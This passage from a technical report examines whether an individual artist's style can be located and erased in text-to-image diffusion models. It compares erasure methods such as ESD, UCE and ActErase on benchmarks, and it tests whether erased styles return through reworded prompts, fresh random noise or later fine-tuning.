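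Somepalli and colleagues also found that some styles are easier to separate from their subjects than others. They prompted the model for paintings of dogs by artists it imitated well, and measured how far the score dropped compared with a prompt that named no subject. The drop tended to be smaller for artists who had painted varied pictures (a correlation of 0.57). Picasso's style transferred well to dogs, but the styles of Fra Angelico, who painted religious scenes, and Antoine Blanchard, who painted Paris streets, transferred less well. This makes sense, because if nearly every Blanchard in the training data shows a Paris street, the model has few examples from which to learn his brushwork separately from the street.

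### An artist as a combination of tags

A CSD score comes without an explanation, whereas *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) introduces ArtSavant, a tool meant to describe a style in words that an artist or a judge could read. Its vocabulary has 260 terms covering 16 aspects of art, including medium, colour, brushwork and subject matter. ArtSavant uses CLIP to tag each picture, then looks for combinations of tags that recur in at least three of an artist's works.

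No single tag was unique to one artist. About 40% of the artists use simple colours, for example, but only about 15% combine simple colours with Impressionism in the same works. As more tags are combined, fewer artists share the combination, until only one is left. This is close to Goodman's view that a feature may be characteristic of an artist only in combination with others.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the tool on 372 artists, each with at least 100 works on WikiArt. Using only the tags from a set of unseen works by one artist, the tool ranked the right artist first 61.6% of the time and in the top ten 88.4% of the time. Their best-known result comes from a separate part of the tool, a neural classifier that doesn't explain its answers. For about 89% of the artists, it correctly identified the artist of at least half of the held-out works. They take this as strong evidence that most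 artists have a unique style.

The result is strong evidence that most artists are recognisable, which is not quite the same as having a unique style. A classifier may recognise Canaletto partly because he painted Venice. "Unique" also means unique among these 372 artists, so adding a close follower of one of them could change the answer. The tags are rough too. When three people checked each of 1,000 tags, a majority rejected 17% of them, and all three gave the same answer for only 51% of the tags.

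Moayeri and colleagues then prompted three models, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney, with the titles of real paintings and the artists' names. They counted an artist as at risk of imitation if the classifier attributed at least half of the resulting pictures to that artist. On average, about 20% of the 372 artists met this threshold. The classifier recognised more than three-quarters of the generated pictures for sixteen artists, including Van Gogh, Monet and the living Polish painter Jacek Yerka. For about a quarter of the artists, it recognised fewer than one in twenty.

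The 20% could be too high because using the titles of real paintings asks the model for the artist's usual subjects as well as the style, which makes recognition easier. It could also be too low because a picture that looks a lot like one artist's work may be matched to a similar artist instead, as Moayeri and colleagues saw when they had people check some of the results. All three models are also several years old.

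If an individual style is a combination of shared features, a generator may have no separate part for it. For example, each tag that describes Canaletto's style also applies to other painters, and the model needs all of those features for other purposes.

### Which layers control a style?

The earliest attempts to find style inside a diffusion model used causal tracing, in which researchers run the model once on a normal prompt and once on a corrupted one. They then copy internal values from the first run into the second, layer by layer, to see which ones restore the missing attribute. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) adapted this to styles, objects, colours and actions. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the values that restored an attribute were spread over much of the network that generates the image, but were concentrated in one place in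 the text encoder. Basu and colleagues later found no such place in the text encoders of two newer models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd.

Basu and colleagues therefore tried a more direct test. The prompt affects the picture through cross-attention layers, which normally all receive the same prompt. They gave most of these layers a prompt asking for an object in the style of a named artist, and gave a few neighbouring layers one asking only for the style of a painting. If the artist's style disappeared from the picture, those few layers controlled it.

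Three of the 70 layers in SD-XL were enough to control style, as were two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues searched for layers that worked across their whole set of style prompts, so these locations apply to style in general. The three layers in SD-XL also controlled facts, so they aren't specific to style. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney's pictures, had its control points in much the same places as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the location seems to depend more on the model's design than on what it has learned. In DeepFloyd, however, the locations changed from prompt to prompt.

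In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied individual artists' styles in models with a newer design. They ranked each model's blocks (groups of layers) by how strongly an artist's name affected the picture through each block, then withheld the name from the highest-ranked ones. In PixArt-α, withholding it from four blocks made the styles of about 80% of the artists unrecognisable by CSD. For Picasso, they usually had to withhold it from six to eight blocks, and for Van Gogh from about 12.

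This measures something about each artist but doesn't isolate any one artist, because the same blocks also process the rest of the prompt. Van Gogh's name acts through more of the model than most artists' names do, which is another reason to be cautious about using him as a test case.

The larger limitation is that these experiments work by withholding words, so they show only where the artist's name has its effect. The model's ability to produce thick, swirling strokes may be stored elsewhere.

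Some evidence suggests that the look of a style also depends on layers that don't read the prompt. In *DiffSim*, Song, Liu and Shou (2024) compared pictures using the self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which relate each part of a picture to the other parts. Shallower layers and noisier steps were better for judging similarity of style, while deeper layers and less noisy steps were better for judging similarity of meaning. This result again concerns style in general, and it complicates the common view, summarised in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), that cross-attention brings in the meaning of the prompt and self-attention deals more with layout. Gandikota and colleagues also damaged other artists' styles when they fine-tuned layers that don't read the prompt, which is further evidence that these layers affect style.

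### Looking for smaller units

A layer has many functions, so researchers have looked for smaller units within it. Single neurons are usually poor candidates, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, which *TIDE* (2025) describes as a network encoding more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to pull them apart. If $x$ is the list of numbers that a layer produces, the autoencoder computes

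$$h = S(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad x^{\text{rec}} = W^{\text{dec}}h + b^{\text{dec}}$$

as *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) sets out. The new list $h$ is usually much longer than $x$, but the function $S$ sets most of it to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $x^{\text{rec}}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because only a few entries of $h$ can be active at once, each one tends to settle on a recurring pattern, and researchers interpret it by looking at the pictures that activate it.

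*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that changing these features can steer a diffusion model's output, and *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions that Cywiński and Deja have applied them to unlearning. But the features don't always correspond to anything a person would name. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, treat this as one of the method's two main problems. To address it, they specify the concepts in advance and train the autoencoder to represent them, an approach they tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

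Steering a picture with a feature doesn't show that the feature represents an artist's style. A feature for thick paint, for example, would be an element of general style. A feature for McKernan would have to be active for McKernan's pictures whatever they show, stay inactive for Mucha's, and account for most of the look. Moayeri and colleagues found that no single tag identifies an artist. A single feature may not either, in which case the developer would have to target several features that act together.

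### Style as a direction or a subspace

Another approach is to look for a direction among the network's numbers, or a set of directions, and subtract it. Jia and colleagues' StyleDecoupler does this for networks that interpret pictures. It relies on a difference between two of them. CLIP learns from pictures with captions, so it retains both subject and style. DINOv2 learns from heavily altered copies of pictures, so it mostly ignores style. StyleDecoupler takes a style vector $s$ based on CLIP and a content vector $c$ based on DINOv2, both supplemented by written descriptions from a language model, and subtracts most of what they share:

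$$s_{\text{pure}} = s - \alpha\,\frac{s \cdot c}{|c|^2}\,c$$

It then rescales the result. The factor $\alpha$ shrinks as $s$ and $c$ become more alike, because Jia and colleagues accept that some styles are tied to some subjects.

Automatically grouping WikiArt pictures by StyleDecoupler's vectors matched the artists 41.8% of the time, compared with 36.1% for CLIP alone. StyleDecoupler therefore only partly separates style in general from content. It doesn't isolate one artist's style, and because it works on networks that analyze pictures rather than generate them, it doesn't identify anything a developer could delete from a generator.

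DICE, a method by Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *DICE*, comes closest to isolating one artist inside a generator. When a user asks Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a flower in the style of Van Gogh, the method has the model make three pictures: the flower by Van Gogh (A), a road by Van Gogh (P) and the same flower by Monet (N). It matches up similar patches of the three and looks for directions $u$ that make this ratio large:

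$$\rho(u) = \frac{u^{T}\,\Sigma_{AP}\Sigma_{PA}\,u}{u^{T}\left(\Sigma_{AA} + \lambda\,\Sigma_{AN}\Sigma_{NA}\right)u}$$

$\Sigma_{AP}$ measures how the model's internal features vary together across the two Van Goghs, and $\Sigma_{AN}$ does the same for the two flowers. The numerator rewards directions that the Van Goghs share, and the denominator penalises directions that the flowers share. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\Sigma_{AA}$ normalises the scale.

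The best directions together form a "style subspace". Zhang and colleagues tried subspaces of 8 to 32 directions and got the best results with 12 to 21. With fewer, some of the style remained, and with more, the picture acquired odd textures. This is some evidence that the model represents even one artist's style through a dozen or more factors. DICE subtracts these directions while the model generates the picture and doesn't change the weights, so the model can still imitate Van Gogh when DICE is turned off.

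What DICE treats as Van Gogh's style also depends on the comparison. He and Monet both used visible brushstrokes and bright outdoor colour. Because the two flower pictures share these qualities, the formula treats them partly as content and tends to keep them. If the third picture were a photograph of a flower, the same qualities would count as style. DICE finds features that distinguish Van Gogh from Monet in three pictures, and these may not distinguish him from other artists.

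Removing one style's direction also shortens any other style's direction that overlaps with it. Suppose a model represents Monet's style by one direction and Sisley's by another, and the cosine between them is 0.6. Removing everything along Monet's direction leaves Sisley's with $\sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 0.8$ of its length. If the cosine is 0.9, only 0.44 is left. CSD has difficulty telling the two painters apart, which suggests that their directions could be close in some networks, though it doesn't show how close they are in a generator.

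### What theory says about separating factors

Disentanglement is the separation of independent factors in a network. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee disentanglement.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that each picture depends on two independent quantities, the roughness of the brushwork $z_1$ and the amount of sky $z_2$, and that both follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Now define

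$$w_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model built on $w_1$ and $w_2$ can produce the same pictures, equally often, as one built on $z_1$ and $z_2$. But changing $w_1$ alone changes both the brushwork and the sky. A researcher can't tell from the pictures alone, however many they collect, which pair the model should use. Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of independent factors has infinitely many scrambled alternatives of this kind. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

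The theorem rules out a guarantee of separating style only when a model has no labels and no further assumptions are made. Image generators learn from captions, so the theorem doesn't show that style is inseparable in them. But captions are weak guidance, because they name artists alongside the subjects those artists usually painted. Blanchard's name appears with Paris streets, and the captions don't indicate which features of the picture are due to him and which to Paris.

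Later theorems are more encouraging. In 2021 Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues studied training on pairs of pictures, one an altered copy of the other. They defined content as whatever the alterations never change, and style as whatever they may change. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this training recovers the content without the style. In 2023 Cian Eastwood and colleagues extended the result to recover style factors as well, by training separate parts of the network, each to ignore all but one kind of alteration.

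These proofs depend on which alterations the researcher chooses. If the alterations are blur and shifts of colour, then "style" means sharpness and colour. To isolate McKernan's style, a researcher would need an alteration that repaints a picture as somebody else would have painted it and changes nothing else. No such operation exists for real paintings. DICE approximates it by prompting the generator for the same flower by Monet, so if the model mixes style with subject, the result can mix them too. And if McKernan's choice of nymphlike women is part of the style, as Goodman might say, the alteration would have to change the subject as well.

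### Why adding a style is easier than removing one

An adapter avoids most of these difficulties because it stores its changes separately. For one of the model's weight matrices $W$, a LoRA adapter learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. An adapter of rank 4 adds 2 × 768 × 4 = 6,144 weights, about 1% as many. Subtracting $BA$ restores $W$ exactly, and doing so doesn't require knowing what the numbers in $BA$ mean or whether they separate style from subject.

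General training leaves no such record. Each step nudges the weights a little, and after $T$ steps they are, in the simplest case,

$$W_T = W_0 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T)$$

where $g_t$ is the correction from the pictures in step $t$ and $\eta$ sets its size. The finished model contains only the total. If one weight is 0.7, nothing about that number reveals how much of it came from Van Gogh. Even a developer who had saved every correction couldn't simply subtract the ones that involved his paintings. Each correction depends on the weights at the time, so the later ones, including those from photographs of dogs, would have been different if the model had never seen a Van Gogh.

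An adapter can be so small because the original model can already produce most of what a style requires. Song and colleagues mention that a LoRA adapter can reproduce a style from a few pictures. The adapter probably only has to make the model combine elements it can already produce, such as a flowing line and an acid green, in the right proportions. Detaching the adapter removes the learned combination but leaves the model able to produce each element.

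A model that learned McKernan's style in general training may produce it by combining the same visual features that an added style uses. McKernan's name would then be one way to prompt that combination. Other artists' styles need those features too, so the ease of adding a style is, if anything, a reason to expect that removing one will be hard.

One possible shortcut is to train an adapter on Van Gogh's paintings and subtract it from the original model. This may well suppress his style, but there is no reason to expect the result to match a model that never learned from him. A model that can already imitate him needs only a small change to do it better, and the adapter records that change rather than what the model had already learned.

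A style doesn't need its own place in the weights to be removable. Further training might suppress one artist's style without affecting similar artists' styles, even if that style is spread through the whole network. The developer would then have to test what the changed model can still do.

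## How is a style erased, and does it stay erased?

Almost every erasure method starts from a name. To erase McKernan's style, a developer gives the model the words "Kelly McKernan", works out how they affect its calculations, and changes the model until they no longer have that effect. The methods differ mainly in where they make the change. Some retrain whole layers, some rewrite a few matrices that process the prompt, and others switch off single units or alter the numbers passing through the network while it makes a picture.

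### Training a model away from a style

Much later work builds on the method that Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, usually called ESD (for Erased Stable Diffusion). ESD uses two copies of the generator. One stays frozen as a reference, and training changes the other. At each step the frozen copy predicts the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the artist's name $c$ as the prompt and once with no prompt. ESD combines the two predictions into a target, which *Obliviate* restates in essentially this form:

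$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)]$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen weights. The first term is the prediction with no prompt. The bracket is the difference that the name makes. Guidance multiplies the same bracket and adds it when a generator makes a picture, but ESD subtracts it, and $\eta$ sets how much. Training then adjusts the second copy to shrink

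$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

so that its prediction with the name comes to match the target.

Suppose that at one point in the picture the frozen copy predicts 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 with the name. A guidance setting of 7.5 turns these into 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. If $\eta$ is 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Once the second copy predicts −0.1 for the name, guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, provided the copy still predicts 0.2 with no prompt. The name now pushes the picture away from the style as strongly as it used to push towards it. In a model that had never been trained on the name, the name would have little effect, whereas ESD trains the model to move away from the style when the name is in the prompt.

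ESD doesn't need any of the artist's paintings, because the model generates both the predictions and the half-finished pictures. It also takes little compute. In the tests for *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, a run took about four and a half hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. But ESD can only target what the model already associates with the artist's name. If the model mostly associates "Van Gogh" with swirling skies in blue and yellow, the training mostly acts on those and may hardly affect the model's ability to imitate his muted Paris still lifes.

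Other methods use a different training target. In the version Pham and colleagues describe, the developer picks a harmless "anchor", such as "a painting", and trains the model to treat the artist's name like the anchor. A second penalty discourages changes to whatever the developer wants to keep. An anchor too close to the artist's name leaves some of the style in place, while one too far away damages other pictures.

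Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*, avoid the choice with MiM-MU, a method that trains the model to respond to the name as the frozen copy responds to no prompt. This is ESD's target with $\eta$ set to zero. In the example above, that target is 0.2. They reason that, of all the outputs that carry no information about the name, the model's unprompted output differs least from what the name used to produce.

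### Rewriting the layers that read the prompt

The cross-attention layers multiply the prompt's embedding by matrices of weights, and a developer can rewrite those matrices directly. Let $e$ be the embedding of the artist's name, $a$ that of a neutral replacement, and $p$ that of any prompt to protect. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), an early method of this kind, replaces a matrix $W$ with the matrix $W'$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

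$$\lVert W'e - Wa \rVert^2 + \sum_p \lVert W'p - Wp \rVert^2$$

The first part makes the name act like its replacement, and the second keeps the protected prompts working as before. The sum has an exact solution, so finding $W'$ takes a single calculation and no training. But the two parts conflict, so the solution is a compromise.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, replace the compromise with a stricter rule. They collect the embeddings they want to protect and find the directions in which those embeddings have almost no length. They then change the weights only along those directions. If the matrix $P$ keeps the permitted directions and discards the rest, the edited weights are

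$$W' = W + \Delta W\,P, \qquad \text{with } Pp \approx 0 \text{ for every protected } p$$

so $W'p$ is almost the same as $Wp$, whatever the edit $\Delta W$ contains.

This rule requires a larger edit when the target resembles something protected. Let $d$ be the difference between the embeddings of "Kelly McKernan" and the neutral replacement. The edit has to cancel the effect of $d$, but it can act only on $Pd$, the part of $d$ that lies in the permitted directions. That part may be short if the developer has protected Mucha and other Art Nouveau artists. If it is a fifth as long as $d$, the smallest edit that works is five times as large as it would be without the rule, and a larger edit can do more harm to unprotected prompts.

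Wei and colleagues designed their method to remove violent and sexual imagery. The edited model produced 80% fewer harmful pictures than the unedited one, with some loss of image quality. They varied how strictly they applied the rule from layer to layer, because shallow layers mostly handle textures and edges that many subjects share. That makes sense for violence, but brushwork is largely texture, so protecting texture could also protect part of a painter's style.

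Edits to these matrices change only how the words in a prompt affect the output, so a user may still be able to get the style by describing it.

### Switching off units and replacing activations

A feed-forward layer processes each position in the picture separately. It expands a list of numbers into a longer list, applies a simple function to every entry, and compresses the result. ConceptPrune, a method from 2024, finds entries in the longer list that respond to the target over several denoising steps and permanently sets them to zero, which is called pruning. Since one entry often responds to several unrelated things, pruning can also damage the model's ability to generate other things. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ConceptPrune largely removed churches from Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the model's success rate on other objects was only 66%.

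ActErase works on the same layers but replaces values instead of deleting units. Sun and colleagues run the model on pairs of prompts, one with the target and one without, and record the activations, meaning the numbers that each layer produces. Their software marks entries that matter more with the target than without it. Whenever the model later makes a picture, the software overwrites the marked entries with average values from the harmless prompts:

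$$x_{\text{new}} = M \odot x_{\text{average}} + (1 - M) \odot x$$

Here $M$ is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each marked entry, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If a layer produces (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the averages are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and only the first entry is marked, the result is (0.2, 0.1, 0.4).

Image quality depends on marking the right entries. Sun and colleagues measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower score is better. When they used the method to erase nudity, FID was 16.7 with the marking and 84.6 when they overwrote every entry.

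They also erased the styles of three painters, generated pictures from 50 prompts for each, and had a classifier rank the likely artists. The table shows how often the classifier ranked the erased painter first or among the top five.

| Method | Van Gogh first | Van Gogh in top five | Picasso first | Picasso in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80% | 96% | 20% | 100% |
| ESD | 36% | 78% | 0% | 56% |
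| UCE | 2% | 30% | 2% | 56% |
| ConceptPrune | 0% | 18% | 0% | 48% |
| ActErase | 0% | 10% | 0% | 30% |

The top-five figures are more informative. After ESD, the classifier no longer ranked Picasso first for any picture, but he was still among its five best guesses for more than half of them. The third painter was Leonardo. The classifier never ranked him first even before erasure, so a score of zero afterwards is no evidence that his style has gone.

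ActErase and DICE (Zhang and colleagues) both leave the model's weights unchanged, so they suit a company that runs the generator on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

### Models that write or draw one token at a time

*Obliviate* adapts ESD to image generators that build a picture from visual tokens. At each position, such a model scores every possible next token, so the ESD formula can work on these scores instead of noise. The most direct version of this failed in a demonstration that tried to erase Coca-Cola branding, because image quality collapsed before the branding disappeared.

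The trouble arose because the predictions with and without the prompt continued different half-finished pictures, so their difference reflected everything that differed between the two pictures. *Obliviate* makes both predictions from the same half-finished picture. It also trains on every position at once, which had a visible effect within 20 steps, whereas the branding was still there after 40 steps of training on isolated tokens. It matches the full set of probabilities at each position because several tokens would often do equally well.

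On the Liquid generator, *Obliviate* cut the nudity score on a set of difficult prompts from 91.58 to 3.15. Its main tests cover nudity, gore and brands. A logo takes up only a few tokens, and the shared half-finished picture helps the training find them. Singling out tokens is less useful for a painter's style, which affects almost all of them.

*Obliviate* surveys related tools for language models, including methods that rewrite stored facts, methods that scramble activations linked to unwanted material, and one that trains a model on altered next-word predictions, much as ESD trains on altered noise predictions. These methods target facts and harmful text. An author's style is harder to specify. If a developer applied ESD's formula to "in the style of H. G. Wells", the training would lower the probability of the words that his name had made more likely. But in the experiment on eight authors,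 Wells could be identified from content words, function words or grammar alone. The training would therefore have to shift many small probabilities, most of them for words also needed in everything else the model writes.

### Scoring an erasure

Many researchers compare methods on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with pictures of 20 kinds of object in 50 styles, such as a dog in the style of Van Gogh. They use a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on these pictures, erase one style, and generate new pictures. Classifiers then supply three accuracies:

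- **Target style gone** (unlearning accuracy) is the share of pictures prompted with the erased style that the classifier does not assign to it.
- **Other styles kept** (in-domain retain accuracy) is the share of pictures prompted with other styles that the classifier still recognises.
- **Subjects kept** (cross-domain retain accuracy) is the share of pictures in which the classifier still recognises the object.

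Cheng and colleagues report results for 11 methods, averaged over all 50 styles. Six of them are in the table.

| Method | What it does | Target style gone | Other styles kept | Subjects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | trains the model to react against the name | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| UCE | rewrites the layers that read the prompt | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| Concept Ablation | trains the name to act like an anchor | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
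| SalUn | retrains selected weights and rehearses other material | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| SDD | trains towards the changing model's unprompted output | 83.8% | 75.3% | 77.4% |
| MiM-MU | trains towards the frozen model's unprompted output | 80.1% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

None of the 11 methods reached 90% on all three measures. The targets of ESD and MiM-MU differ only in $\eta$, with MiM-MU aiming at neutral and ESD aiming past it. Aiming past neutral seems to erase a style more completely but do more damage to other styles, though the two methods also train on different pictures. SDD aims at neutral too, but it takes its target from the model it is changing, so the target deteriorates as the model does.

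*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reports better results on ten of the benchmark's styles. A method called ACE scored 100% for the target, 98% for other styles and 95% for subjects, and an improved version raised the last two figures to 99.2% and 97.9%. Ranking these scores against those in the table would be risky, because the choice of targets and the details of the test can change a score by nine points. ESD kept 94.0% of subjects in one study and 85.0% in the other.

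Those ten styles are also a mixed group. Cubism, Expressionism and Impressionism are movements, Crayon is a technique, and Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh are artists. The benchmark represents even the artists with stylised pictures of things like dogs and sandwiches, so in this report's terms it tests general styles, some of which carry an artist's name. A method that passes has removed a look that the model could apply to any of 20 objects. An individual style that also depends on the choice of subject, or that changed over a career, may be harder to remove.

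The averages hide large differences between targets. When ESD erased Monet, the model kept only 67% of other styles, compared with 86% when it erased Impressionism. Another method, EAP, did the least damage to other styles when it erased Monet, so ESD's result may not be due to Monet's style overlapping with more of the others. A third method, RECELER, kept at least 95% of subjects for nine of the ten targets but only 82% when it erased Van Gogh. The damage seems to depend on the combination of method and style, so a developer can't assume that a method that worked for one artist will be as safe for another.

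### Damage to other artists

An average over many styles is a poor measure of how erasing one style affects the styles most similar to it. When one of 50 styles is erased, the other 49 should remain. If the erasure completely destroyed one of those 49 and left the rest untouched, the score for other styles would still be 98%. The destroyed style might be that of a painter whose work resembles McKernan's.

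Pham and colleagues erased McKernan's style with five methods and then prompted the models with the names of 24 other artists, including the painter Thomas Kinkade and the illustrator Michael Whelan. They compared pictures from before and after the erasure using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, where zero means identical. After erasure with ESD, pictures prompted with McKernan's name had changed by 0.64 and those prompted with the other artists' names by 0.54. ACE gave the same two figures. UCE changed the pictures less, by 0.61 for McKernan and 0.42 for the others.

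Those are large changes for artists whose styles were not meant to be erased. But LPIPS is sensitive to any visible difference, so a picture can score badly because its composition changed, even if the style is intact.

The proposed remedy is to train on varied prompts instead of the artist's name alone, such as a request for a fox with a bushy tail in McKernan's style. With this change, ESD altered the other artists' pictures by 0.44 instead of 0.54, and erased McKernan about as thoroughly as before. The other four methods also altered those pictures less by this measure, but their improvements were smaller. With ACE, McKernan's own pictures changed less too, which suggests a weaker erasure.

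Pham and colleagues suspect that the fox is part of the problem because McKernan never painted one, so the model's picture of a fox may contain little of McKernan's style for the training to remove. They also warn that their other measure, the CLIP score, can make a successful erasure look like a failure. It measures how well a picture fits its prompt, and a picture that shows the fox in no particular style can score higher than one that keeps the style and gets the fox wrong.

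One common way to limit damage is rehearsal, in which a method such as SalUn retrains the model on a selection of things it should keep. Cheng and colleagues found that this protects the selection and not much else. When they erased Van Gogh while SalUn rehearsed the 20 objects, the model still lost other styles, such as ink art. In a test using captions of everyday scenes that had played no part in the erasure, FID rose from 37.3 to 49.7 with SalUn but fell slightly, to 34.4, with MiM-MU, which doesn't rehearse anything.

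Shi and colleagues protect the target's neighbours explicitly. If $P_F$ picks out the target's directions in the network and $P_N$ those of its neighbours, their method multiplies the weights by

$$P_c = (I - \beta P_F) + \gamma P_N P_F$$

The first part removes what lies along the target's directions, and the second restores whatever the neighbours share. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of these two parts. Later stages find image regions that still respond to the target and blank out the network's values there.

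The detailed results are for flowers and dogs, which come in many similar kinds. After the bluetick hound was erased, the edited model kept 76% of its accuracy on other breeds, compared with 57% for UCE and 67% for the version of ESD that changes the layers reading the prompt. After the camellia was erased, it kept 84% on other flowers, compared with 58% for UCE and 63% for ESD. Across four such tests, accuracy on similar kinds fell by between 16% and 24%, and in two of them the target was not completely erased. RECE, an older method, kept 73% on the other breeds and removed the bluetick completely, so the advantage over the best rival can be small.

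This method is harder to apply to artists. To find neighbours, Shi and colleagues search a large list of concepts, such as Wikipedia titles, and discard any that are too abstract or whose pages get too few views. That works for dog breeds, but McKernan's nearest neighbours probably include living illustrators with no Wikipedia page, and the popularity filter would drop little-known artists, who have the most to lose.

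The other difficulty is what the model produces afterwards when a prompt includes the target's name. In the simplest case, there is one direction for McKernan and one for Mucha, the cosine between them is 0.6, and both strengths are set to 1. The first step removes McKernan's direction completely, and the second adds back 0.6 of its length in Mucha's direction. A user who typed McKernan's name would then get a weaker version of Mucha's style. This would be harmless if the target were a dog breed, but for an artist whose clients want flowing lines and a nymph, the result might still be good enough to replace a commission.

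Zhang and colleagues, who developed DICE, think the underlying mistake is treating a style as an object, and that erasing it with tools made for objects tends to damage the content too. The blanking stage in Shi and colleagues' method is one such tool, since it is better suited to an object in one part of the image, such as a dog in a corner, than to brushwork.

### Different words and different noise

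People who deliberately set out to recover an erased concept often succeed, but an erasure can also fail in ordinary use.

Adding everyday detail to a prompt can sometimes bring back an erased concept. Pham and colleagues used ESD to erase five objects, including the cassette player, and counted an erasure as successful when a classifier's top five guesses did not include the object. ESD succeeded for 93% of bare prompts such as "Image of Cassette Player", but for only 64% of prompts that placed the object in a scene, such as a stage during band practice. With training on varied prompts, ESD succeeded for 69% of the bare prompts and 86% of the scene prompts.

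They also erased Mario, the video-game character, and had another model rate how strongly the results resembled him on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the test prompts described him without using his name:

| Method | Prompts with only the name | Prompts with a description and no name |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6 | 77.3 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 48.5 |
| AP | 6.1 | 38.1 |
| AGE | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 1.4 |

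UCE did worst on descriptions, as you'd expect from a method that only changes how the model handles particular words. ACE did best, probably because it changes the model's predictions without a prompt as well as those with one, so it doesn't rely on the user typing the name. Training on varied prompts helped AP and AGE with descriptions but made the other three methods slightly or moderately worse.

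Mario is easier to describe than most styles. A few words about his clothes and moustache identify him, whereas a description of McKernan's style would also fit other artists' work. The tests with reworded prompts covered celebrities, objects and Mario, so they don't show how often a description brings back an erased style. They are still a good reason for developers to test descriptions as well as names.

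A generator also starts each picture from fresh random noise, so one clean picture is weak evidence that the next will be clean. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested this on models from which nudity had supposedly been erased. The researchers made one picture for each of 200 prompts and dropped the prompts that produced nudity. They then made 20 more pictures for each remaining prompt, using different noise. Nudity returned in 4% of the new pictures with ACE, 7% with ESD, 12% with RECELER and 25% with EAP.

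Even the lower figures matter to someone who makes several pictures at a time. If every picture had an independent 7% risk of failure, a batch of four would contain at least one failure about 25% of the time. ESD's overall failure rate was similar in both tests, at 14% with one picture per prompt and about 13% with 20. One picture per prompt therefore gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it can't show that a particular prompt is safe.

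The researchers' solution is to concentrate training on the noise that brings the target back. At each step they generate pictures from 20 random starts, use a classifier to find the four that show the target most clearly, and train on those. This reduced the return rate to between 0.5% and 10%, but increased ESD's training time from four and a half hours to seven and a half. The same change to EAP, tested on the ten UnlearnCanvas styles, raised the score for the target from 95% to 99% and preserved slightly more of the other styles.

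The measured return rate is for nudity, and styles may behave differently. The starting noise strongly influences a picture's composition, and therefore whether it contains a naked figure. A style can appear in any composition, so its return might depend less on the noise.

### Later changes to the model

Developers keep changing their models after erasing a style, if only because another artist may ask for their style to be removed too. Cheng and colleagues erased six styles one after another and retested the earlier ones each time. With the erasure method SalUn, 84% of pictures prompted with the first style were free of it after the first erasure, but only 64% were after the sixth. The second style came back to a similar extent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that SalUn had only hidden these styles.

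MiM-MU kept the erased styles out of at least 92% of pictures at every stage, but the model gradually lost other abilities. The average of its scores for other styles and for subjects fell from 91% after one erasure to 67% after six. With SalUn, the same average fell from 85% to 60%. Generators can imitate hundreds of artists, so a company that handled removal requests this way could ruin its model long before it had met them all.

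Erasing many targets together can also make other subjects less recognisable. Pham and colleagues had a model rate how recognisable other celebrities remained, on a scale from 0 to 100. They scored 80 after ESD erased one celebrity, but only 32 after it erased ten at once. With ACE, they scored 74 after one and 77 after ten, but ACE was less successful at removing the ten.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also undo erasure. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George and colleagues (2025) found that erased concepts could return after further training, even on unrelated material. This matters most for generators with public weights, because their users often fine-tune them. Someone training a model to draw better houseplants might accidentally bring back an artist's style.

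## Can a model imitate an artist whose work it was not trained on?

A developer could avoid having to erase an artist's style by leaving the artist's work out of the training data. Later fine-tuning on pictures of houseplants would then have no erased style to bring back. But users can teach a model styles it lacks, so the protection depends on how much effort that takes.

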